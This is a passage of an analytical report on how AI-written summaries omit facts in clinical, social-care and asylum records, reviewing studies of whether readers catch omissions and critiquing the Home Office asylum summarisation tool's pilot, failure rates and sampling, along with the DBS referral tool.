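*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) collected treatment decisions from clinicians who had read model-written summaries of cases. Across 100 examples, these decisions correlated only weakly with six automatic measures of summary quality. For example, ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, had a correlation of 0.17 with one type of decision. The amount by which a summary shortened the case did not explain the changes in decisions either. Scores for similarity and length are therefore poor substitutes for asking people to decide. But the researchers did not remove a known fact, so the results don't show how an omission affects decisions.

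*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether physicians could still find the facts they needed when they had a model's summary. Eight physicians each answered 19 questions about the histories of the same eight patients with heart failure. For some patients they had only the record, and for others they also had the summary. When they had the summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions. Accuracy was 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could miss a modest loss of accuracy.

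This is encouraging, but the questions made the task safer than ordinary work. A physician who has to answer a question about drug contraindications will notice if the summary doesn't mention them, and can then open the record. The questionnaire in effect gave the physicians a fact list, whereas a manager reading about Mrs Bell has no question prompting her to check whether Mrs Bell can afford food.

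A larger trial has the same limitation. Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, tested a tool that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record. Twenty participants from seven specialties completed tasks on 200 cases, with the tool or with the record alone. They finished 37.6% faster with the tool. Experts who did not know which method had been used rated the work for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Work done with the tool was no worse than work done with the record alone by more than a margin set in advance. Completeness is the most relevant measure here, because an omission by the tool could have made the work less complete. But the researchers did not plant any omissions, and a user of a search tool has to know what to ask.

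Trials in live hospitals are more realistic, but they make it harder to trace a decision to a missing fact. The Stanford pilot used real patients but recorded doctors' safety ratings, not changes in treatment. According to TechTarget, its researchers called the high omission rate the biggest remaining hurdle. A registry entry copied by Syfrah describes a trial that gives some clinicians a chart-summarising tool from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, and compares them with colleagues who don't have it. Any difference in their decisions could come from saved time or better organisation as well as lost facts, so this kind of trial can't replace the experiment with planted omissions.

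The nearest evidence from social care concerns an earlier step, finding the relevant information in case notes. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested models on notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help caseworkers trace themes through a case, but could not correctly identify which notes contained information about the family's goals, especially in complex cases. A summary based on the notes the models selected could therefore omit relevant facts. The study did not test whether such omissions would change caseworkers' decisions.

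### How readers use a summary

A reader who can open the full record may still miss the omission, because the summary affects where she looks. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), a small study of professionals who help patients reduce their risk of heart disease, many participants read the AI summary first and then checked particular charts. One said, "my eyes would be more focused on confirming it". Readers who check this way can catch a false statement, but they may miss an omitted fact because the summary contains no claim about it to confirm.

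Anchoring means giving too much weight to whatever one reads first. *First Impressions* (2026) describes an online shopping experiment that tests for it by showing people an AI summary either before or after customers' reviews. A council could run the same test by having some managers read the notes before the summary and others read the summary first. If those who read the notes first make better decisions, the order matters even when everyone has the same information.

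Studies of AI advice have measured over-reliance more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

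The radiologists could see the mammogram when they made these mistakes, whereas a manager who reads only a summary has no other evidence to check it against. But a wrong suggestion pushes the reader towards a particular wrong answer, while an omission only removes a reason for the right one. The percentages therefore can't predict how often omissions mislead people.

Training may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Physicians whose ChatGPT gave advice with planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose ChatGPT gave sound advice.

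### How often people catch omissions

In Biro's study of AI-drafted messages, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught only a quarter to a third of planted omissions, about the same as for other errors. This is still the most direct figure on whether readers notice omissions. The audit described earlier found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes from AI scribes, or 154 in every 1,000. If clinicians reviewing those notes did as well as Biro's physicians, they would catch about 39 to 51 of the 154 and miss more than 100.

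Other researchers expect omissions to be harder for people to detect than false statements. Kahl and colleagues say this directly, but they collected physicians' comments and did not measure how much the physicians missed. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn speech into clinical notes, also suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to spot. It cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That result is far better than the one Biro and colleagues found, but speech-recognition errors often leave a visibly wrong word on the page.

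Whether reviewers notice a gap probably depends a lot on what they already know. The social worker who visited Mrs Bell may remember the empty fridge and notice that the summary doesn't mention it. The manager never met her, so the summary should go to the social worker first.

#### Two measures of the same reviews

*CARE*, the screening system with a statistical guarantee, includes a small test of whether flags help. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 summaries of consultations or hospital stays. They read the source, highlighted important sentences the summary had missed, and then edited the summary. In 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random, they also saw the system's flags.

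Without flags, the clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions, as labelled by GPT-5. They did better than the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues, but their instructions were to look for missing facts and they spent about 11 minutes on each summary. With flags, the researchers report two figures, 79.0% and 60.3%. The first counts every omission that either the clinician highlighted or the system flagged. The second counts only those that the clinician highlighted. The published percentages imply the following split:

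| Out of every 100 omissions | Flagged by the system | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by the clinician | 38 | 22 |
| Not highlighted | 19 | 21 |

The 79.0% therefore includes 19 omissions in every 100 that were flagged on the screen but that the clinician did not highlight. Clinicians may have agreed with a flag and seen no need to highlight the same sentence, or they may have ignored it. The researchers did not record whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag, so the 79.0% is the share of omissions they had a chance to see rather than the share they recognised.

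The rise from 50.4% to 60.3% is better evidence about the clinicians themselves, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.08). One clinician's share barely changed, from 70% to 71%, while the other two clinicians' shares rose from 63% to 76% and from 20% to 33%. Reviews took about as long with flags (11.3 minutes) as without (11.4 minutes).

The flags did not clearly improve the finished summaries. In GPT-5's check of 70 edited summaries, editing reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician saw flags. One clinician rewrote most of the summaries from scratch and so relied less on the flags. The clinicians were also co-authors of the paper, and an earlier version of the system produced the flags. A service should check what the corrected summary contains, because a flag helps Mrs Bell only if someone acts on it.

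### What to do with a flag

A useful flag includes the missing fact and its location in the record, as the fact-by-fact checker's flags do. A flag for Mrs Bell might read: "Not in summary: skips meals about three days a week because she cannot afford food. Source: home visit notes, page 2."

Naming one missing fact is also risky, because the reviewer may correct that omission and stop looking. In the *CARE* study, the clinicians still found 22 omissions in every 100 that the system had not flagged, but they were searching deliberately. A busy manager might take a single flag to mean that nothing else is missing.

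The physicians who worked with Verma and colleagues valued the references in their summaries, but some disliked scrolling to the bottom of the page to see them. Such references support only what a summary states, so an omission flag needs to link to the passage in the record that the summary left out. That passage can mislead if the reader sees it alone. For example, a note from March may say that Mrs Bell cannot afford food, while a note from May says that her benefits have started. The flag should therefore show the date and the surrounding text, and point to any later note on the same subject.

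Someone then has to decide whether the fact belongs in the summary. A practitioner can recognise that a problem ended years ago or that the summary already mentions it elsewhere, but people tire of false alarms. The clinicians in the *CARE* study saw an average of 25 flags per review, and only 17.7% of them matched an omission on GPT-5's list. The clinicians' own highlights matched it even less often, at 15.2%, so the list may have been too narrow. Gao and colleagues found a similar problem with an automatic judge that looked for false statements in Scout's answers. When people reviewed a sample, they found that the patient's record supported most of the claims the judge had flagged.

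A service can limit this burden by showing critical facts first and asking for a short reason when someone dismisses one. It could also use those reasons to check whether staff were dismissing flags without reading them. Some facts call for action whether or not anyone corrects the summary. If a flag shows that Mrs Bell sees no point in going on, someone should contact her that day.

### Letting a model add the missing fact

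A model can also repair the summary without waiting for a person. Nagar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *uMedSum*, built a system that first removes statements the source doesn't support and then adds missing information in four steps:

1. It selects important sentences from the source and key phrases from the summary, and converts each into an embedding.
2. It compares every selected sentence with every phrase. A sentence's coverage score is its similarity to the closest phrase.
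3. It treats any sentence with a score below a threshold as missing.
4. It tries the missing sentence at each position in the summary and inserts it where a language model rates the resulting text as most natural.

The system copies the sentence word for word, so this step can't invent a fact. It can still copy an outdated one, or separate a remark from the sentence that explained it. It could also miss facts that the summary has softened, because "a history of falls" would probably be similar enough to a sentence about two recent falls for the system to treat them as covered. A model that rewrites the summary to include the fact would produce smoother text but could alter or drop something else.

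Two orthopaedic surgeons compared the system's summaries of radiology reports with those of an earlier method, without knowing which was which. Where at least one summary had an invention or a gap, they preferred the new system in 46% of cases and the earlier method in 8%, and considered both inadequate in 23%. This comparison covers the whole system, which also used a different prompt and removed inventions. The added sentences alone had a smaller effect, raising the QuestEval score from 0.35 to 0.39 on radiology reports summarised by GPT-4.

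Nagar and colleagues also show a case where the repair failed. A chest X-ray report described a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and a feeding tube that had slipped back and needed moving. The first summary wrongly said there was no pneumothorax and included two other unsupported statements. The system removed all three, leaving only "Left basilar atelectasis" (a partly collapsed area at the base of the left lung). It then selected the sentence about the tube as important, but found no key phrases in the short summary to compare it with, and reported that nothing was missing. The final summary mentioned neither the pneumothorax nor the tube. Any service that automatically removes doubtful statements should therefore check for omissions again, using a method that still works when very little text is left.

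Automatic repair can also make a summary too long to be useful. On hospital discharge notes, *CARE* surfaced an average of 71 sentences for summaries that were about 17 sentences long. If a model inserted all of them, the summary would be about five times as long, and the reader might miss the most important facts.

For records about vulnerable people, it is safer for the model to draft the added sentence, with its source beside it, and for a practitioner to approve it. A checker should then examine the revised summary for omissions and invented details. To test whether this works, the tester can give another group in the decision experiment the incomplete summary with a flag. In the invented example, 80% of managers arranged food after reading the complete summary and 40% after reading the incomplete one. If 70% did so with the flag, the flag would have recovered 30 of the 40 percentage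 points lost.

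## Judging the checks that public services run

Public services seldom publish experiments of this kind. They more often publish a pilot, a staff survey or a spot check, and the reader has to work out whether it could have revealed an omission. The best-documented case is the Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which turns the transcript of an asylum interview into a short summary for the caseworker who decides the claim. Open Rights Group says the tool runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

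### What the 2024 pilot measured

The Home Office tried the tool in two decision-making units, for eight weeks from May 2024 and another eight from September. In the first phase 60 caseworkers used it and 15 did not, and in the second 45 used it and 15 did not. They logged details of their own cases, 334 with the tool and 95 without. The department chose the two units because they were available. It does not mention in its evaluation assigning people or cases at random, so the groups with and without the tool may have differed in other ways.

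Caseworkers with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 minutes with one.

In the pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation does not separate the two faults, so the 9% is not an omission rate. Since the national rollout in April 2026, specialists have checked only a small sample, so caseworkers presumably now receive summaries that would have been removed in the pilot. The pilot's reassuring findings come from caseworkers who used only approved summaries, and may not apply to the rollout.

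One of those findings was that the tool had no visible effect on the quality of decisions. Reviewers examined some decisions from both groups, upheld a similar share in each, and did not link any of the faulty ones to the tool. The evaluation doesn't give the number of decisions they examined. Reviewers would also have had to compare the summary with the transcript to trace a faulty decision to an omission. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but they couldn't have reported the influence of an omission they hadn't noticed.

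The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That is six of the 26 people who answered the first-phase survey, out of 60 users, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 42%. Only six of the 45 users in the second phase replied, and the department left their answers out. Critics of the tool often quote the 23% as a share of all caseworkers, which the survey does not support. The survey's most relevant result for omissions is that only 11 of the 26 said the summary gave them the right amount of information, though some of the others may have wanted less.

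The summaries had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said this was why they saved little time. References can also help caseworkers notice a possible omission. If every reference pointed to the first 20 pages of a 50-page transcript, a caseworker might wonder what was in the other 30.

### What the checks since the rollout have counted

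Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live use between April and July 2026. Illingworth, citing the department's response to a freedom-of-information request, reports that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. A news report from the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, gives the same failure rate, citing the campaign group's study of the tools.

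The passes and failures add up to 184, which leaves 19 summaries unexplained. A summary goes to a second review if it fails or if a checker flags it, so the 19 may be summaries that checkers flagged without passing or failing them. In that case, 64 summaries should have gone to second review. The reported number is 56, so eight would still have been waiting. This is only a guess, which the Home Office could easily confirm or correct.

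Of the 56 summaries that had a second review, 30 failed again. The same set of checks can therefore produce several failure rates.

| How the failures are counted | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failed the first check | 45 of 203 | 22.2% |
| Failed the first check, without the unexplained 19 | 45 of 184 | 24.5% |
| Failed the first check, if all 19 also failed | 64 of 203 | 31.5% |
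| Failed the second review | 30 of 203 | 14.8% |

The second review can only lower the failure rate, because it covers only summaries that failed the first check. The lowest figure looks the most careful because two people examined each failure, but nobody rechecked the 139 passes. If a second reviewer failed one in ten of those passes, there would be about 14 more failures, bringing the total back to 44. A fairer design would also send the second reviewer a random sample of the passes, without revealing the first verdict.

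A more serious problem with all these rates is that a low score for relevance cannot by itself fail a summary. Relevance is one of the five criteria on which the specialists score each summary, and it covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. According to the Home Office's description of its marking rule, which Illingworth quotes, a summary fails only if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for consistency. Consistency means that the summary's statements agree with the interview, which is close to faithfulness.

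Suppose a woman describes two arrests at protests and mentions once, near the end of her interview, that her brother has threatened to kill her for leaving her husband. The summary describes the arrests accurately but omits the threat, which may be her strongest reason for needing protection. A specialist could give the summary full marks for consistency and the lowest mark for relevance, judge it useful for getting to know the case, and still pass it.

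A specialist who noticed that the threat was missing might decide that the summary was not useful, so some of the 45 failures may be serious omissions. But that depends on the specialist, and we can't tell from the pass rate how often it happens. The relevance scores would be much more informative. If the specialists have filled in the form for all 203 summaries, the Home Office already has the best available evidence on how often its tool omits important facts, and could publish it.

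The marking rule also makes it hard to tell whether the tool has become worse since the pilot. Open Rights Group calls the 22% and the 15% significantly higher than the pilot's 9%, but according to EIN it also acknowledges that the procedure for failing a summary is unclear. The pilot's specialists removed summaries for missing information, which alone is not enough to fail a summary under the current rule, so the current failure rate might be even higher by the pilot's standard. But specialists can now fail a summary for being unhelpful, which may not have been a reason for removal in the pilot.

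### What a sample of 203 can establish

If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, a confidence interval shows how far the failure rate in the sample might be from the rate among all summaries. The Wilson interval is a standard choice:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share that failed, n is the number checked, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 45 failures in 203, the interval runs from 17.0% to 28.4%. With the 30 failures from the second review, it runs from 10.6% to 20.3%. Both intervals lie above 9%, so the difference from the pilot is unlikely to be due to chance in choosing the sample. A change in the marking standard could still explain it.

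Critics have focused on how few of the summaries the specialists checked. Open Rights Group puts the share at 0.3%, based on an estimated 70,000 cases over the four months. Illingworth makes the same calculation using an average of 17,515 cases a month. That average is for cases handled, and nobody outside the department knows how many summaries the tool produced.

The precision of the estimate depends on the number of summaries checked, and hardly at all on the share. If the tool had produced only 7,000 summaries, the specialists would have checked nearly 3% of them, but the margin of error would only have fallen from 5.7 percentage points to 5.6. About 740 checks would bring the margin down to 3 points, whether the total was 7,000 or 70,000.

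Checking only a small share of summaries matters for the people whose summaries nobody checks. In the pilot, specialists protected claimants by removing faulty summaries before use. Checking a sample can only give an estimate of how many faulty summaries are in use. If the first-stage results are typical, between 170 and 284 of every 1,000 unchecked summaries would fail the Home Office's own test.

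A sample of 203 is also too small to rule out rare but dangerous omissions. Suppose the specialists had looked for summaries that left out an account of torture and found none. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one at which a clean sample would occur 5% of the time:

(1 − r)²⁰³ = 0.05, so r ≈ 1.5%

At that rate, 150 of every 10,000 summaries would omit an account of torture, even though the check had found no problem. Dividing 3 by the number of summaries checked approximates this rate.

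These calculations work only if the sample was random. If specialists picked short interviews, or cases from one office, the failure rate in their sample could be very different from the national rate. A larger sample chosen the same way would narrow the margin of error without correcting the bias. According to EIN, Open Rights Group found that the Home Office had refused to explain how it tests the tools for quality assurance.

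The results of the 203 checks may soon be out of date. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a WIRED article saying that the model is GPT-4 and that OpenAI will retire it in January. If the Home Office moves its tool to another model, it will need to check a new sample. A newer model would probably omit less, but the existing checks can't show that.

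### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

The government's main response to concerns about the summaries is that caseworkers also have the transcript. A Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims". In an April 2026 answer recorded by Parallel Parliament, Alex Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence, and that routine quality checks cover whether they have considered every document submitted in support of the claim.

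Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reviewing the transcript. Ministers say both that the tool saves this time and that caseworkers still read everything, but he argues that it saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. This objection is serious but slightly overstated. Someone who already knows the outline of a claim may read 50 pages faster without skipping any, and caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher on what the claim was about.

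The pilot's time logs can't show whether caseworkers with a summary saved time by reading the transcript faster or by skipping part of it. A simple test would be to ask caseworkers, after they have decided a case, about a fact that is in the transcript but not in the summary. If those who had a summary answered as well as those who didn't, the saving would appear to come from faster reading. If they did much worse, they would be using the summary in place of part of the transcript, whatever the rules require.

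Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing that calls for the tools' suspension, point out that the Home Office does not require caseworkers to check the summaries against the source transcripts. A caseworker could follow the rules, read both documents and still not notice that the summary omits the brother's threat.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. At a failure rate of 22%, about seven of every 32 summaries they opened would be faulty. Seven reports from a national service are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the summaries. The low number suggests that caseworkers either seldom notice faults, like the physicians who missed most planted errors, or seldom report them.

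High staff turnover may make this worse. An inspection of asylum casework in general, reported by EIN, found that 882 decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2%. Those who left had typically been in the job for about 11 months. The inspectors also found limited quality assurance and a management focus on productivity. A new caseworker under pressure to finish cases has good reason to rely on the summary and little experience of what it should contain.

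It is also unclear whether the tool has made the asylum system faster. Open Rights Group calculates that the average number of initial decisions a month has fallen by about 42% since April 2026, compared with the same period in 2025, while the average time from interview to decision has risen by 29%. This does not show that the tool slows anyone down, because there may have been fewer cases to decide. WIRED reports that the number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June.

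### The legal opinion

In March 2026, shortly before the rollout, lawyers at Cloisters chambers assessed the asylum tools in Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. Under the legal test for refugee status, a decision-maker has to examine all the material facts to determine whether the claimant has a well-founded fear of persecution. They argue that because the tool writes new text instead of indexing the transcript, the decision-maker sees those facts through that text, which may "filter out" crucial ones.

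The lawyers also object that the Home Office has not explained what the 9% in the pilot measured. It has not said what counted as accurate, what standard a good summary had to meet, or whether the faulty summaries contained invented information or ordinary mistakes in summarising. Without knowing the standard, outsiders cannot tell whether a low failure rate means that the tool is good or that the test was easy.

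The lawyers' other main concern is that the Home Office does not show claimants the summaries. A claimant who doesn't know that a summary exists cannot point out that it omits a threat from her brother. EIN reports the lawyers' view that using the tools may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality, and that claimants could use these findings to challenge decisions.

The opinion also measures the tools against the government's own AI Playbook, which tells departments how to use AI safely and lawfully. It concludes that the Home Office is not following the Playbook in important respects, or that there are serious concerns that it isn't. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office later confirmed in reply to a parliamentary question that it had not followed the Playbook's principles, and that it referred to the pilots in its explanation.

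A campaign group commissioned this advice, and no court has ruled on it. It relies on public information about the tool, so it does not show that a summary has ever caused a caseworker to overlook evidence. Its argument about material facts is much weaker if caseworkers read every transcript closely, but its objection that claimants are not told does not depend on how closely caseworkers read.

### Summaries of barring referrals

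The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps the lists of people who are barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Employers have to refer staff who may pose a risk, and a caseworker first decides whether each referral should go further. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a tool that summarises the evidence for this first decision. Most of its information comes from a transparency record that the DBS published in October 2026.

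About 16 caseworkers use the DBS tool for roughly 1,200 referrals a month, or 75 each. When a caseworker first opens a file, the tool attaches a summary that cites the source document for every point. The asylum summaries in the pilot had no such citations. The DBS has also listed its tool in the government's public register of algorithms, but the asylum tool does not yet appear there. The Home Office says that development of its tools began before registration became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively.

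The DBS tested the tool on made-up data, then 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, then about 140 real cases. It has not published an accuracy figure. Even if the testers found no critical omissions in the real cases, the true rate could still be as high as 2.1%, or about 25 referrals a month.

The record lists omissions among the tool's risks, but the automatic checks it describes are designed to catch unsupported statements. The tool uses one model to describe the images, another to help find relevant passages in the file, and a third to write the summary. One check then tests whether the summary follows logically from the evidence, and another tests whether it stays close to the passages that the search found. As Illingworth points out, if the search misses a page, the summary can leave out a fact that never reached the third model, yet still pass both checks and have a working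 citation for every statement.

The DBS also relies on caseworkers to review the source material and on managers to check a sample of cases. To find out which stage needs work, someone testing the tool could plant a serious allegation on one page of a long referral and record whether the search finds it, whether the summary includes it and whether the caseworker acts on it.

The person named in the referral has some protection against a false or exaggerated summary, because the DBS sends them the information it relies on and gives them eight weeks to respond before it bars them. There is no equivalent protection against an omission that makes a case look harmless. If the caseworker closes the referral at the first stage, the person referred has no reason to object, and the children they work with will never hear about the summary.

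### Notes in social care

English social care has no national set of checks like those done on the 203 asylum summaries. Most of what is known comes from interviews with staff, such as those by the Ada Lovelace Institute. Interviews are good for discovering kinds of error that nobody thought to look for, but they can't provide an omission rate because social workers can only describe the omissions they noticed.

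A council can run a small check of its own, but should be cautious about what it concludes. If it compares 20 summaries with the recordings and finds no critical omissions, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. If fifteen councils used the same product and marking form, each checked 20 summaries, and found no critical omissions, their combined results could lower that limit to 1%. They would also need to report their results separately, because one council's prompt or caseload might cause omissions that the others do not have.

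Social care has one advantage over asylum work because the social worker who reviews the note has usually just met the person and can compare the note with what she remembers. A council should find out whether she reviews it that afternoon or a fortnight later, when her memory of the visit may come largely from the note.

### Questions for an auditor

An auditor should first ask who wrote the fact list, and whether they wrote it before reading the summaries. For asylum interviews, an experienced decision-maker outside the team that built the tool should write the list, and it should include who threatened the claimant, why, and whether the danger continues. When an MP asked about benchmarks and error rates in April 2026, Norris pointed to the methods used in the pilots, according to Parallel Parliament. Those methods were mainly case logs, surveys and interviews, which cannot replace such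 a list.

Outsiders may find it difficult to learn more about the pilot. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner ruled that the Home Office could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilot tests, under exemptions that protect policy-making and information given in confidence (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). An auditor with access to the files could still examine the specialists' standard and publish a description of it without revealing anyone's case.

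The auditor should then find out how the checkers drew their sample. The checkers should select summaries at random from a complete list of those the tool produced, and report how many were on the list, how many they checked and what happened to every one. Such a report would have explained the missing 19. If the checkers also examine high-risk cases, such as very long interviews, they should report those results separately so that these cases don't distort the overall rate.

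The easiest thing to check is whether an omission can fail a summary, because the auditor can read this in the marking rule. The auditor can also add a summary with a planted omission to the checkers' normal work. If the checkers notice the omission and the summary still passes, the rule is at fault. If they miss it, they need a list of facts to check the summary against.

Next, the auditor should ask for the results by group. The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but the Home Office acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test every characteristic. The 203 later checks have much the same problem. If ten of them concerned claimants with a particular disability and two of those failed, the confidence interval for that group's failure rate would run from 6% to 51%. Even if half the 203 summaries were about women and half about men, the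 failure rates would have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. A service that wants to compare groups has to plan to check more summaries from the smaller ones. Paired records like Rickman's would require fewer cases, but they only work for attributes that do not affect the claim.

According to Parallel Parliament, the Home Office completed an equality assessment before the pilots and intended to publish an updated one once both tools were in use. Illingworth reported in October 2026 that the assessments were still unpublished. The auditor should ask whether the updated version gives measured failure rates for each group or only describes the risks.

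Finally, the auditor should ask whether the person can see the summary. The Home Office said, in another answer recorded by Parallel Parliament, that it does not release details of its processes or tools to asylum claimants, and that AI has not changed this. Yet claimants can already correct the interview record, so the department could send the summary with it and ask whether anything important is missing. Some claimants would ask for trivial additions, and some would need an interpreter or a lawyer. But the woman in the example could see within a minute that the summary does not mention her brother.
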